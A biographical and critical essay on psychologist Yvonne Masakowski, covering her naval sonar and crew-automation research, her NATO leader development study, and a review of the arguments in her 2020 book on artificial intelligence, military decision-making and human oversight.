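# Yvonne R. Masakowski: from human factors research to the Naval War College

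## Training in psychology and work in naval human factors research

Yvonne R. Masakowski is an American psychologist who worked on human factors for the US Navy and later taught leadership at the US Naval War College in Newport, Rhode Island. Human factors is the study of how people perceive, decide and act when they use machines, and the design of machines to suit them. Readers interested in AI and security are most likely to know of her as the editor of *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security* (2020), a collection of essays on AI in war and society. Her name also appears in NATO reports on cognitive warfare, the attempt to disrupt, influence or change an opponent's decisions by exploiting human thinking. Her earlier work dealt with the narrower problem of how well a sailor can judge a situation when most of his information comes from a computer display.

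Masakowski earned a bachelor's degree in experimental psychology at Rutgers University and a master's in psychology at the University of Connecticut, where she specialised in psycholinguistics, the study of how the mind produces and understands language. She then earned a doctorate in psychology at the City University of New York, as well as a master's degree that she writes as "MPhil". This degree may not have been in philosophy, because doctoral students there can earn an MPhil in any subject on the way to a PhD. She also holds a diploma from Seminar XXI, a course in foreign policy and national security that the Massachusetts Institute of Technology runs for officers and officials, and she studied biomedical ethics at Yale.

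Nearly all of this comes from the "About the Editor" note in Masakowski's own 2020 book, which gives no years for any of it. *Yvonne Masakowski*, an interview that the American honour society Phi Beta Kappa published some time after July 2020, provides some outside support for her time at Rutgers by listing her as a member from that university. In it, she says the Rutgers course that changed her most was Perception and Psychophysics, and that its teacher, Marilyn Shaw, told her that perception is unique to each person and shapes how that person thinks and decides. Most psychologists would accept this idea, and it is a natural starting point for someone who went on to study displays, because a display's designer decides much of what its user perceives.

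### One sonar contact and the terms of the field

To stay hidden, a submarine's crew relies mostly on passive listening, which gives the direction of a sound but not its distance, so the crew has to infer the distance. Suppose that software has sorted the sounds into contacts, meaning detected vessels or objects, and that the operator's screen marks one of them as a distant merchant ship. Its bearing, the direction in which it lies, hardly changes. This can mean that the contact is far away, or that it is close and travelling parallel to the submarine. A researcher at the Navy's undersea laboratory in Newport, writing for the Naval Submarine League, used this ambiguity to show what expertise involves. People who are not yet experts often assume that the contact is far away unless it lies straight ahead, and never test the other explanation.

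Situational awareness means knowing what is happening around you, what it means and what is likely to happen next. The engineer Mica Endsley gave the standard definition in 1995, and *All at Sea with User Interfaces*, by Fay, Stanton and Roberts, applies it to submarine control rooms. The operator in the example has the first part, since he sees the contact. But if the ship is close, he has misread the steady bearing, and his forecast of where the ship will be in ten minutes is also wrong. Fay and colleagues add that no one in a control room holds the whole picture. It is spread across operators and screens, so a mistaken label on one console can reach people who never saw the original signal.

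The OODA loop describes the same episode as a cycle. John Boyd, a US Air Force officer, modelled decision-making as a repeated sequence of observing, orienting, deciding and acting. The operator observes the bearing and orients by fitting it to what he knows. The officer in charge decides to turn the submarine, and the turn changes the geometry and produces new bearings to observe. Armed forces value speed because the side that completes the cycle sooner can act before its opponent has caught up. *Modelling of Small Unit Tactical Decision Making in a Constructive Simulation* builds this competition into software for simulated soldiers, but also calls the models of Boyd and Endsley theoretical and hard to program directly. Automation shortens the loop by doing some of the observing and orienting, but if the software orients wrongly, the crew reaches the wrong decision faster.

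How much the error matters depends on the human's role. With a human in the loop, the software proposes the label "distant merchant ship" and a person must approve it before the system acts on it. With a human on the loop, the system updates the picture by itself while a person supervises and can step in. An error can get through in the first arrangement if the operator approves labels out of habit, and in the second if he is simply busy elsewhere, because the system proceeds unless he steps in.

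Fay and colleagues describe two submarine accidents that illustrate this. In April 2015, the sonar operators of a Royal Navy submarine in the Irish Sea classified the trawler *Karen* as a merchant ship, and the crew overestimated her distance. The submarine ran into the trawler's nets. British investigators found that the equipment had worked properly and that the command team had too much to process to reassess the contact in time. In the other accident, the USS *Greeneville* surfaced underneath the Japanese vessel *Ehime Maru*, partly because a screen that repeated sonar data in the control room was out of order. The *Karen* case complicates the view that human judgement is the safeguard against faulty machines, because there the people made the error.

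The Newport researcher's remedy was to give experts access to the raw data. Experts often go back to it to confirm information from automation or a junior colleague, and a system that shows them only processed results limits how much they can use their experience. That seems right, but checking takes time, and the crew that met the *Karen* had none to spare.

### London, Newport and the papers of 2000

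Masakowski's earliest firmly dated post is in London. The Croatian Ministry of Defense's *IAMPS 2000 Proceedings* (2001), from a military psychology symposium held in Split in September 2000, contains two papers under her name and lists her at the Office of Naval Research International Field Office. The Office of Naval Research funds the US Navy's science, and its London office worked with researchers abroad, running a visiting scientist programme and supporting conferences, including the one in Split. The Navy now calls the organisation Office of Naval Research Global. Its technical director, Jefferies (2024), in *Technology Innovation for Naval Warfighting*, gives its mission as obtaining, coordinating and making available scientific information from around the world. The only source for Masakowski's title there, Associate Director for Human Factors, is her own note, which doesn't say when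 she started or left.

She wrote one of the Split papers, on sonar operators in the American and British navies, with Neil Hardinge of Britain's Defence Evaluation and Research Agency. The two navies' operators hunted the same kinds of target with slightly different systems and sometimes with different success. The cause could lie in the equipment, the tactics, the organisation of the team or the habits of the individual operator. To find it, the researchers used cognitive task analysis, a family of interview and observation methods for studying what experts notice and how they reason while they work. Operators broke their task into steps, and interviewers asked novices and experts which cues and strategies they relied on. The researchers were also preparing a single scenario for crews from both navies so that they could compare the answers. Part of the study was to find out what operators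 did instead of following written procedures. Masakowski also measured trainees' heart rates as a sign of stress.

The method drew on the psychologist Gary Klein's account of recognition-primed decisions. Klein studied people such as firefighters and pilots, and held that experts under time pressure recognise a familiar pattern and act on it without comparing options. Masakowski and Hardinge likened this to the way chess masters see configurations where a beginner sees separate pieces. On this view, a display that breaks up the pattern impairs the recognition that experts rely on. Their example was that some sonar screens laid out relative bearings along a straight line instead of around a compass.

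The study was in its second year, and the paper describes its results as "somewhat sketchy". It gives no figures comparing the two navies and acknowledges that individual performance is hard to explain with so many uncontrolled variables. The researchers hoped to address this by playing standardised sonar signals, in different amounts of noise, to experts and novices from both countries. The paper's main performance result comes from another researcher, McDevitt, who found that sonar teams did better as they used more procedural rules, but that a test of whether they knew the rules did not predict their performance. The teams needed 14 days of practice to learn to use more of the rules. The paper is therefore a careful research plan and does not show which navy's methods or displays work better.

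Her other paper, which she wrote alone, is about smaller crews, which the Navy called "optimized manning", at a time when money was short and technology was getting more complex. Rear Admiral Craig Dorman told the same symposium that the Navy spent about $24 billion a year on 546,000 active-duty people and lost about 45% of its recruits before the end of their first tour. Masakowski reported on a joint programme of the US Navy and the Royal Navy that was meant to supply technology for their planned warships, the American DD 21 and the British Future Surface Combatant. Its immediate task was to hold four workshops, where specialists from both countries would list what each country was developing and look for gaps.

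The paper's central idea is that designers should allocate functions between people and machines by starting from human abilities and weighing each trade-off. She was firm that in the future "it will be the human who oversees the automated command and control systems", supplies the context and makes the critical decisions. In the terms of the sonar example, she wanted people both on the loop and in it. She did not show how a smaller crew with more systems to watch would find the time for both. She mentioned the worry about leaving damage control on the DD 21 to automation, but did not examine whether it could be done, and focused instead on how technology would change recruitment, training and fighting. Feasibility surely deserved more room, since her promise of human oversight depends on it.

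There is also reason to be wary of workshops as a method, because experienced people can be wrong about what helps them. In an experiment reported in the Naval Submarine League article, the Newport researcher gave submarine officers a new kind of information and afterwards asked them what it would improve. They expected it to help the timing of a shot but not the accuracy of their estimate of the target. The data showed that it helped the accuracy but not the timing. A programme that starts from expert discussion therefore needs trials to follow. Fay and colleagues cite Masakowski's crewing paper only as a sign that navies want fewer people aboard, but they have a concern very close to hers, that each remaining operator may have more data to process.

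By 2007 she was a human factors engineering psychologist at the Naval Undersea Warfare Center in Newport, according to the publisher's page for Cook, Noyes and Masakowski's *Decision Making in Complex Environments* (2007). The centre's Newport division researches, tests and supports submarines, undersea weapons and autonomous underwater vehicles. It is unclear when she joined. Phi Beta Kappa's interviewer credited her with 25 years of government service by the time she retired, around 2020, which would mean that service began in the mid-1990s.

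Her technical writing from these years moves from sonar screens to simulated control rooms and unmanned vehicles. In her 2020 note she lists a chapter on synthetic virtual environments and combat system design in the book *Computing with Instinct*, but the title she gives belongs to a 2009 conference paper. The chapter, written with S. K. Aguiar, came out in 2011 under another title. She and Aguiar discuss how to measure the thinking and performance of a team that meets only in a virtual space, without the eye contact and gestures that people use as feedback in a real room. They expect such environments to help a team share information and reach situational awareness, and they see a role for immersive three-dimensional models in ship design. The reference list includes a 1978 paper on how people allocate their mental capacity by an M. L. Shaw, very probably Masakowski's teacher at Rutgers.

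Masakowski also lists a post as science adviser to the Chief of Naval Operations' Strategic Studies Group, which brought officers together in Newport to develop new concepts of naval warfare for the US Navy's senior officer. Her note is again the only source, and it has no dates, but the appointment can't be later than 2016, when the Navy closed the group.

### *Decision Making in Complex Environments*

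Masakowski edited the 2007 book *Decision Making in Complex Environments* with Malcolm Cook, who lectured on military and aerospace human factors at Abertay Dundee, and Jan Noyes, professor of human factors psychology at Bristol. The book starts from the observation that designers automate complex systems to help people with difficult mental work, and it covers the roles that the human, the technology and the procedures then play. It has more than 30 contributions over 458 pages. Military uses take up the largest share, and other chapters deal with business, medicine, government and aviation. There are also separate parts on teams and on measurement.

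Some of the chapters bear directly on the questions of her sonar study. Klein's pattern appears again in a chapter on emergency incident commanders. AeroSafety World's *Decision Management* (2007), a notice in a flight safety magazine, quotes its finding that effective commanders relied mostly on fast recognition and avoided slow analysis that would overload their working memory. Another chapter considers replacing some radio speech between pilots and air traffic controllers with text. Controllers would not have to remember messages that stay on the screen, and text could prevent mishearing errors in routine exchanges. The contributors were less sure about using it in unusual situations, such as when an aircraft is running low on fuel.

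It is unclear how much of the book Masakowski wrote herself. In her 2020 note she lists it as a book she edited, then names four chapters she wrote, all for other volumes, which suggests that her part was mainly editorial. In remarks quoted by AeroSafety World at the time, she said that technology had made real progress in reducing clutter and presenting information in a form that suits the human mind. She also warned of trade-offs between human decision makers and the automation that supports them, at a time when the amount of information already strained people's attention. She didn't specify the trade-offs in those remarks, but one is clear from the sonar example, where the filtering that spares an operator from overload also removes the raw data he would need to catch the filter's mistakes.

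Reviews of the book in the safety press were friendly. The *RoSPA Occupational Safety & Health Journal* called it "a provocative revelation and invaluable reference tool", in a line the publisher chose to quote. AeroSafety World mostly described the contents and printed extracts. Neither review is much evidence of how psychologists judged the research.

In July 2009 Masakowski published an article, whose title begins with "Trade-offs", on how autonomous unmanned systems affect the performance of the people who work with them. In the opening chapter of her 2020 book, she predicts that people will rely more and more on AI because it can analyse and manage vast amounts of data, but she also warns about the risks. She had described the same data overload in 2007, but by 2020 machines were doing much more than organising what appeared on a screen. In 2000 she had been confident that a human would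 still make the critical decisions, which had become harder to assume by 2020.

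## Leadership teaching at the Naval War College and for NATO

After researching how people operate equipment, Masakowski taught officers who command ships and staffs at the US Naval War College. The college is in Newport, as is the undersea laboratory where she had worked, and has educated officers since 1884. Students spend most of a year there studying strategy, national security and joint operations, and can earn a master's degree. Some also research leadership. *Stockdale Leader Development Concentration Cohort Presents Research* (DVIDS, 2026) describes a group of students who presented work in May 2026 on the competencies a Navy captain needs.

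Steele (2018), in *NWC College of Leadership and Ethics Elevates Flag, Senior-Executive Leader Development*, reported that Admiral John Richardson, then head of the Navy, established Masakowski's department, the College of Leadership and Ethics, in April 2018. Its tasks include shaping and overseeing the leadership education of all the Navy's admirals. It also teaches a core course, Leadership in the Profession of Arms, in which students examine their past performance and their strengths and weaknesses. Masakowski was an associate professor of strategic leadership and leader development. She can't have held that post in this college before it was established, though she may well have taught elsewhere in the War College earlier.

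Masakowski writes in her 2020 note that she taught leadership, ethics, cross-cultural competence and the humanities to graduate students, and gave executive courses to admirals and Navy lawyers. She doesn't list the courses, but Steele describes one such course, without mentioning her, which gives some idea of how the college teaches people of that rank. In November 2018, 32 senior Navy officials spent a week away from their offices. Beforehand, they filled in a personality questionnaire, and a faculty member spent two or three hours discussing the results with each of them. During the week they coached one another, because an admiral has few equals nearby who will speak frankly. The faculty had surveyed earlier admirals about what they had needed and built the course around the gaps.

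One participant, Rear Admiral Bette Bolivar, called the week "enlightening and thought-provoking". Steele worked in the War College's public affairs office, so she was unlikely to dwell on complaints in her article. Good feedback also doesn't show whether anyone commanded better afterwards, and the same problem arises with Masakowski's work for NATO.

Masakowski retired from the War College and then became a research fellow there. She gives no dates, but both most likely happened in 2019 or the first half of 2020, because she calls the fellowship recent in a book published in July 2020. The Department of Defense gave her its Superior Civilian Service Award in 2019. She also lists the Czech Cross of Merit and awards from France and Poland for advancing military science and technology. The Czech Republic's highest decoration is the Order of the White Lion, which has a military division, so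 she seems to be mistaken in calling the Cross the country's highest military medal.

### Student papers on ethics and technology

Masakowski also describes herself as a "dissertation thesis mentor" on AI for the college's certificate in Ethics and Emerging Military Technology (EEMT), which requires less work than a doctorate. According to the U.S. Navy's *Naval War College Offers First of its Kind Ethics, Emerging Technology Certificate* (2016), students earn it while working towards a master's degree, by taking four electives instead of the usual three and writing a professional paper. In 2019 the U.S. Naval War College said that the paper is 50 to 60 pages long and that a professor mentors each student through it.

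Tom Creely, a retired Navy chaplain on the faculty, launched the certificate in the autumn of 2016. He and the provost, Lewis Duncan, had taught a single elective on ethics, technology and society the year before, and the students' interest persuaded them that the subject needed more teaching time. About 24 students applied for the new programme and seven enrolled. Four received the first certificates in 2017, and 23 students had earned one by June 2019. The programme had about ten places a year. AI was only one of its subjects, which also included genetic manipulation, drones and cyber operations. One student in the 2019 class asked whether the military should enhance its special operations troops, and another argued against putting weapons in space. So even if Masakowski had supervised every paper on AI, she would have had only a few students at a time.

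That allows for close supervision, and at least one student has credited her with connecting the electives to real uses of AI. The programme also seems to have changed how some students saw AI. Brooke Samples, a civilian from the National Nuclear Security Administration, said in 2019 that she had arrived thinking AI was 20 years away and learned that her colleagues in government were already dealing with it. Masakowski was still mentoring after she retired. She thanks her EEMT students for many hours of discussion that contributed to her 2020 book.

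She also thanks two colleagues. Timothy Demy, the college's professor of military ethics, had spent 27 years as a naval officer and held doctorates from a theological seminary and a university. Masakowski credits him with encouraging her research, teaching and writing. William Bundy, who died shortly before the book came out, led a research team at the college called the Gravely Group. She remembers him as a mentor who tried to anticipate how technology would change people's lives and warfare. A list of the college's advanced research programmes includes a "CIPI Gravely Program", and the initials match those of its Cyber & Innovation Policy Institute. This fits Masakowski's description of Bundy's interests, but it is weak evidence of what his group studied.

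### The NATO study of leader development

Masakowski's largest leadership project was for NATO's Science and Technology Organization, through which member countries do defence research together. Its Human Factors and Medicine Panel, which covers the health and performance of people in military operations, set up a team called HFM-286 in June 2017. She chaired it with Matthew Petersen, a brigadier at the Defence Academy of the United Kingdom. NATO (2022) published the team's 258-page report, *Leader Development for NATO Multinational Military Operations*, in September of that year.

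The team wanted to know what makes a multinational force hard to lead and how armed forces should prepare officers to lead one. Members of a national force share one doctrine and one chain of authority. In a NATO operation, the contingents have different procedures and powers, and their governments may forbid them to do some of what the commander plans. An officer who is good at giving orders may therefore get less done than one who finds out early what each contingent can agree to.

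The team's members came from military education, leadership training, social psychology and the study of cultural competence. They gathered summaries of national leader development programmes, read the academic literature and used NATO forecasts, including the 2015 and 2018 editions of the *Framework for Future Alliance Operations*, to work out what operations might demand of a commander by 2035. NATO summarises the result as a framework of competencies in six domains, which is also meant to help countries align their separate programmes. The invitation to a later workshop in London lists 21 competencies in all (NATO, 2024).

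| Domain | What a leader should do |
|---|---|
| Personal | Uphold principles, value relationships, thrive in ambiguity, show resilience, keep learning |
| Cognitive | Think strategically, use English, reason about ethics |
| Social | Build trust, help people collaborate and communicate, build consensus |
| Professional | Work in NATO, military and cross-cultural settings |
| Technological | Understand what technology can do, understand the effects of using it, integrate it |
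| Transformational | Make the case for change, anticipate what it requires, support it, empower others |

Much of this would suit the head of any large organisation. The entries most specific to NATO are English, consensus, and the ability to work across cultures and within the alliance's structures. They also continue themes in Masakowski's own writing. Of the four book chapters she lists in her note, one is about cultural competence in multinational operations and another is about inclusive leadership in NATO.

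The team recommended that NATO review how it develops leaders, and found a critical need for more education and experience with a multinational focus. It wanted a mixture of education, training and exercises. Exercises seem the most important of the three, because an officer can learn another army's doctrine from a book but will have trouble learning from one whether that army's officers trust him.

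Some of these characteristics may not be teachable. Halldale, a publisher that covers the training industry, ends its notice *NATO Award for Report on "Leader Development for NATO Multinational Military Operations"* (2022) by remarking that some are "more a matter of attitude than training". If thriving in ambiguity is largely a stable trait, a course will do little for officers who lack it, and armed forces would do better to look for it when promoting officers. A possible compromise is to help officers understand their own traits and plan around them, using a personality questionnaire like the one in the Navy's course for admirals.

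### What a commander should know about technology

The technological domain is the closest to Masakowski's earlier career. Suppose that a NATO headquarters receives software that combines drone footage from three countries and marks vehicles that are probably hostile. To understand its capabilities, the commander should know which kinds of vehicle it was trained to recognise, how often it is wrong, and whether it gets worse in snow or when an enemy uses decoys, but she doesn't need to know how to write such a program. Knowing its average accuracy would not be enough, because the operation may take place in conditions where the software does badly.

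The effects of using the software also depend on the people around it. Marked vehicles may arrive faster than the staff can check them, so that checking becomes a formality. One country may refuse to share its original footage, leaving officers from the other two to accept or reject a label without seeing the footage behind it. If they reject it, a more accurate program would do little to settle the resulting dispute about trust, which the framework puts in its social domain.

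Integrating the technology then means deciding where it fits in the headquarters' work. The commander must decide who sees the marks, who must confirm them before anyone acts, and what the staff will do when the system fails. She may also decide not to use it for some tasks. These decisions depend on the other two competencies, because a commander who knows only that the software is fast may use it where a mistake would do the most harm.

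In her 2000 paper on smaller crews, Masakowski gave designers the job of dividing work between people and machines. Under the NATO framework, some of that responsibility passes to the commander, who has to judge a system that someone else designed. This is realistic, since a coalition will always work with equipment its members bought separately. But it is a lot to expect of a general with many other duties, and "understands capabilities" could mean anything from a morning's briefing to months of study. A written exam may be a poor way to test that understanding, since knowing the rules did not predict performance among McDevitt's sonar teams.

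The broad wording has one advantage over a list of particular AI systems, which would have dated almost at once because the team published in September 2022, two months before the release of ChatGPT. Even so, the organisers of the London workshop returned to the subject and named the integration of AI among the emerging topics for participants to review.

### How far anyone has tested the framework

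The panel gave the team its Excellence Award in the month the report came out. The panel had also sponsored the study, so the award is a sign that it was pleased with the work but does not replace an outside review. The framework is based on the judgement of experts who read documents and pooled their knowledge. That is a sensible way to list competencies, but experts can misjudge what improves performance, as the submarine officers in the Newport experiment did.

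Sources differ on how many countries took part. Halldale reported in 2022 that the contributors came from ten countries, together with NATO's transformation command and its school at Oberammergau. The workshop invitation gives the number as six. Perhaps ten countries contributed at some stage and six stayed to write the report, though this is a guess. NATO had 30 members when the report appeared, so on either count most were not directly represented on the team.

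The workshop took place in May 2024, and its organisers promised a "partial content validation" of the framework. In content validation, experts judge whether a list covers what it should and leaves out what is irrelevant. They might say, for instance, that the framework has no entry for handling the press, or that two entries describe the same skill. This cannot establish that officers who score well will lead better. To test that, researchers would have to assess officers before a multinational exercise and then compare their scores with performance ratings from observers who had not seen the scores.

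Montgomery McFate of the Naval War College and Colonel Martyn Forgrave of the UK Defence Academy chaired the workshop instead of Masakowski and Petersen, so the same two institutions led it with different people. Participants came by invitation and received the report in advance so that they could arrive with criticisms. The Defence Academy of the United Kingdom's *Defence Leadership Centre’s research workshop paves the way for NATO* (2024) lists ten countries among those attending, including Ukraine. McFate said the group could "ground test" the report because its members included people with knowledge of the war in Ukraine.

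That was probably the most useful thing the workshop could do, since the team had started work in 2017 and based its picture of future operations partly on even older forecasts. But the academy's account does not list the competencies that participants confirmed, disputed or wanted to add, and NATO does not seem to have published a separate report. Forgrave called the workshop "the start of a process". Major General Peter Rowell, the academy's commandant, expected his counterparts across NATO to include the work in their courses, which suggests that in the summer of 2024 most had not yet done so.

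## The 2020 book on artificial intelligence and global security

Masakowski edited *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security* while the NATO team was still working out what commanders should know about technology. In the preface, she traces the book to hours of discussion with her students, fellow scientists and engineers, some of whom she then invited to write chapters.

In her own chapter, Masakowski also draws on student work, citing two papers she supervised for the ethics and technology certificate. In *A Breach of Trust*, O’Flanagan (2018), a Navy chaplain, called on Congress to regulate how companies collect, protect and use the information that AI systems depend on. In *The Algorithm of You*, Peltz (2018) examined the agreements by which phone apps obtain their users' data. Masakowski dates Peltz's paper to 2017, as its title page does, but he consulted some of his sources in March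 2018. It is unclear whether a 2019 work by Geissler, which she cites several times, was also a student paper. She also cites a 2016 piece she wrote with Smythe and Creely, very probably the Tom Creely who launched the certificate that year.

Masakowski was generous to credit students, but their papers are weak support for large claims. In one case the support is circular. She cites O'Flanagan when she writes that AI will change the roles of individuals, society and the military. O'Flanagan built his paper around the same three levels, which he took from a talk by Masakowski.

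### Who wrote the book

Fourteen other people contributed, several of them from places where Masakowski had worked. Timothy Demy, a professor of military ethics at the War College, wrote about AI and the just war tradition, the Western thinking on when and how it is right to fight. His colleagues Pauline Shanks Kaurin, also a professor of military ethics, and Gina Granados Palmer wrote or co-wrote other chapters. Thomas Choinski of the Naval Undersea Warfare Center argues that AI can speed up the adoption of new technology in a crisis but can't replace the people involved. Another contributor, William Casebeer, is a retired Air Force intelligence analyst who had managed research at Lockheed Martin and at DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency.

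The philosopher Keith Abney expects fighting in space to upset ethical assumptions that people formed on Earth. Two other philosophers, John Shook and Tibor Solymosi, wrote with James Giordano, a specialist in the ethics of brain science at Georgetown University. Casey Hart, who has a doctorate in philosophy, worked at Cycorp, teaching AI what it needs to know to reason about the world. Imre Porkoláb, a Hungarian officer who had served in Iraq and Afghanistan, discusses how NATO could use AI to forecast events and learn from past operations. James Canton, a futurist who advises companies and governments, wrote the epilogue.

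Peltz returned as a contributor, writing with Anita Street, a technical adviser to the US government. They develop the idea in his student paper that enough data about a person produces a digital stand-in for that person, and ask whether the stand-in might one day need protection too. Porkoláb is the only contributor based outside the United States, which makes the group narrow for a book on global security, especially one whose first chapter discusses the aims of China and Russia at length.

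### AI leadership and faster decisions

In the book's opening chapter, *Artificial Intelligence and the Future Global Security Environment*, Masakowski (2020) predicts that the next world war will centre on the control of information. She calls AI leadership the key to "global dominance" because she expects the leading country to manage information best and use this to shape politics and trade in its favour. Her evidence is mostly government announcements. China had said it would lead the world in AI by 2030, and Russia was investing in AI to use information as a weapon.

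Such plans show only that governments believed AI would bring them power. Masakowski compares AI to the longbow, the tank, radar and the aircraft carrier, each of which changed warfare. But rivals soon had tanks and radar of their own, so these examples give little reason to expect one country to stay ahead in AI for long.

Masakowski next imagines sensors from the sea floor to satellites feeding data to AI networks, which would sort it and warn commanders sooner. She writes that it took about 22 minutes to organise a military response to the attacks of 11 September 2001, and that commanders now have less time. She also wants AI to detect an adversary's intentions and forecast events, which is the last and hardest part of situational awareness. Tanks massing near a border can look much the same before an exercise as before an invasion, and more sensors may not show which one is planned.

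Since no country can watch everything, she wants democracies to invest together and share data they have withheld for reasons of sovereignty. She ends this passage with Benjamin Franklin's line about people who give up essential liberty for a little temporary safety. It is an odd choice, because she has just asked governments to give up some control over their secrets to be safer.

Masakowski concludes that people must stay in the loop, because only they understand context, such as a foreign culture or the hierarchy of an organisation. She considers AI to some extent "overpromised and underdelivered" and says that buyers can't apply it like plaster to a crack in a wall, but must first understand the problem. This is the most convincing part of her argument and the closest to her earlier research on sonar displays.

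### Surveillance in cities and homes

Masakowski expects AI, unlike the longbow, to spread beyond the battlefield. She argues that an adversary could turn the network that runs a modern city into a command system for war. Traffic cameras, for example, could show a convoy leaving a barracks, and whoever controlled the traffic signals could stop it at every junction. The same network lets a government watch its own citizens. She quotes Geissler, who calls this a "one-sided Panopticon", after Jeremy Bentham's design for a prison where a guard could watch any inmate without being seen.

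She is also uneasy about devices that people buy for themselves. She writes that Alexa, Amazon's voice assistant, provides a means of monitoring our thoughts. That is an exaggeration. Such a device can record speech, and a company can draw inferences from it, but unspoken thoughts stay private.

She says that people invited this surveillance into their homes "unwittingly". Peltz better explains how this happens. Apps share as much data as possible by default, and their agreements are too long and confusing for most people to read. People who want more privacy have to find and change the settings, and no setting lets them use a free service without giving up any data. Each piece of data may be harmless, but together they reveal a user's habits, beliefs and friends. Sailors and soldiers use the same apps, so an adversary who obtains the data can profile them too.

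Masakowski's remedy is to align the design of AI systems with the values of the society that uses them. O'Flanagan's proposal for legislation seems more likely to work, because companies earn money from the data and have little reason to collect less of it voluntarily. Masakowski also wants AI that can recognise hostile intent before anything happens, but an attacker who lives in a city looks like everyone else until he acts, so a system meant to find him would need much of the surveillance she warns against.

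### Could an officer be court-martialled?

Masakowski reports that her students kept asking whether an officer could be court-martialled for ignoring an AI system's recommendation, or for following one that turned out to be wrong.

Suppose an officer is responsible for a ship's air defence. Software labels an approaching aircraft hostile and recommends firing within two minutes, but she suspects it is an airliner off its route. Sailors may die if she holds fire and the aircraft attacks, but if it is an airliner, firing will kill its passengers.

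American military law punishes disobedience of lawful orders and neglect of duty. A recommendation from software is not an order, so ignoring it would not be disobedience unless a superior had told the crew to follow the system. She could still face a charge of neglect if she dismissed the warning without a good reason. Following the software wouldn't automatically protect her, because the court could ask whether a careful officer would have tried the radio or checked the civilian flight schedule first. The answer to both of the students' questions is "possibly", depending on what was reasonable given the information and time she had.

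What counts as reasonable will change as the software improves. If it was right in 98 of 100 trials, an officer who overrides it will have to explain why, even if the trials included hardly any airliners. She knows the ship's records will show the recommendation. If she follows it and it is wrong, she can blame the designers and the Navy for buying the system, but if she overrides it and is wrong, she will probably take the blame alone. A cautious officer might then approve recommendations she doubts, so her approval would no longer be much of a safeguard.

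Masakowski leaves the answer to policymakers and says that armed forces need doctrine, rules of engagement and legal practices for AI. One useful rule would protect officers who override a system for a reason they can state, even if they turn out to be wrong. French observes in *War and Technology* that debates about the ethics of military AI usually centre on autonomous weapons. The students had chosen a good problem, because an officer is likely to use software that advises her well before she uses a weapon that chooses its own targets.

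### Dominance, collective security and time to think

Masakowski wants democracies to win the race for AI, but she also writes that global security requires "all nations to consider working together". These aims are compatible if she means that NATO and its partners should cooperate and stay ahead of China and Russia, and much of the chapter reads that way. But such an alliance would leave out some nations, and pooling its data to gain superiority would give its rivals a reason to speed up. She recognises part of this problem when she says the competition puts the world's security at risk, yet she also says there is "no time to waste" before investing.

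Her pessimism about adversaries may explain why she accepts that risk. She states in the preface that they will not accept ethical limits. If that is true, agreements with them are worth little. But she doesn't consider there that governments sometimes accept limits out of self-interest, for instance because they fear an accident or can't afford an endless race. Global Policy's *Book Review* describes a different approach in Denise Garcia's *The AI Military Race* (2023), which calls for international norms based on the common good. Masakowski's view still has support among American military writers. Boyce (2025), in *Book Review*, presents George Galdorisi and Sam Tangredi's *Algorithms of Armageddon* with the message that America must master AI in war to remain dominant.

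Her demand for speed is also hard to combine with her demand for human judgement. AI could give people more time to think, but an enemy with similar software could take that time away. If a staff has ten minutes and spends eight gathering information, software that does this in one minute leaves nine for the decision instead of two. But if the enemy's software lets it strike in three minutes, the staff again has only two. Masakowski anticipates this, since she says that AI shortens the decision cycle for both sides and that opponents with equal systems will appear one day.

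Zweibelson (2023), in *Whale Songs of Wars Not Yet Waged*, describes how operators could move from approving an AI's actions to supervising them as AI gets faster, and eventually be unable to keep up at all. Masakowski's position is therefore strongest for work such as logistics and planning, where a staff can usually take another hour, and much weaker for missile defence.

### What her evidence for human oversight tested

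In the preface, Masakowski says that some people see AI as the great problem solver and others as a threat to humanity, and that there is "a bit of truth" in both views. Her main worry is that AI might become fully self-aware and turn dangerous. For the moment, she writes, "we can rest assured" that people in the loop and on the loop will prevent harm. But a system can be dangerous without being self-aware. The software in the air defence example could cause a disaster by mislabelling an airliner while the officer was busy.

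She cites a study of drone operators for the reassurance. In *Supervising and Controlling Unmanned Systems*, Porat, Oron-Gilad and colleagues (2016) used a simulated control room to study how many aircraft one person could handle and, later, how to divide missions among a team. In the first experiment, five experienced operators, all male military reservists, checked the technical condition of five aircraft against a paper list. Each aircraft took them about five minutes, and finding the source of a fault took 13 minutes on average.

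The researchers then marked abnormal readings and put all five aircraft on the screen together. The time per aircraft fell to two minutes, and operators noticed most faults within about five seconds, but they were no better at finding the cause. From the series of studies, Porat and colleagues concluded that with moderate automation an experienced operator could supervise up to 15 aircraft, or control the missions and cameras of up to three. Teams generally did better than one person handling the same number of aircraft.

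These results are useful for designing a control room, but the researchers did not test whether human oversight protects anyone from AI. The faults were technical failures in aircraft, and the operators knew what normal readings looked like. Masakowski may only have wanted an example of people supervising machines, but the study is poor support for her reassurance. Porat and colleagues also give a reason to doubt it in their background section, where they cite earlier research in which heavy automation made people complacent or too ready to accept a machine's output.

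No firm rule backed the reassurance either. When she wrote, Pentagon policy required "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force, which did not mean a person had to approve every shot. Governments have discussed autonomous weapons at the United Nations since 2014 but have not agreed on a treaty, partly because they disagree about whether the rules should be binding.

Her remark that AI had underdelivered was reasonable in 2020 but is now out of date, since AI systems write working software and prove new mathematical theorems. Her point about context has lasted better, because even a very capable system can't take account of something nobody has recorded, such as an allied general's private doubts about a plan, which a staff officer may have picked up over dinner.

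### Machines with a conscience, or only instruments

The book's main disagreement is about whether a machine could share in moral decisions. Casebeer wants engineers to build an "artificial conscience", a system that can reason about moral issues. He describes its components and how to build it, and replies to objections. He concludes that because armed forces are going to use increasingly autonomous systems, building an artificial conscience is morally required if these systems are to work fully as soldiers' teammates.

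Shanks Kaurin and Hart think that talk of machines "making decisions" misleads people. They set out the requirements for being a moral agent in war, and argue that existing AI does not meet them and probably will not for a long time. They add that AI lies on a continuum with swords and chariots, which are clearly tools. If so, AI is not a new moral actor on the battlefield, and people remain responsible.

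Their first argument is better than their second because it directly addresses whether AI has the abilities that responsibility requires. The second relies on a continuum, but a continuum doesn't show that the things at its two ends are alike, because many small differences can add up to a large one. For example, an infant becomes an adult gradually, but only the adult can be guilty of a crime.

The two chapters are also less opposed than they seem. Engineers could program a drone not to fire at a building marked as a hospital, and even to weigh the likely civilian deaths, without anyone treating the drone as responsible for the result. Shanks Kaurin and Hart could accept such a drone as a better tool. The chapters differ mainly over Casebeer's idea of a morally autonomous teammate. If the air defence officer thought of her software as such a teammate, she might believe that it had already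 dealt with the ethics and check its advice less carefully, even though a court could still try only people.

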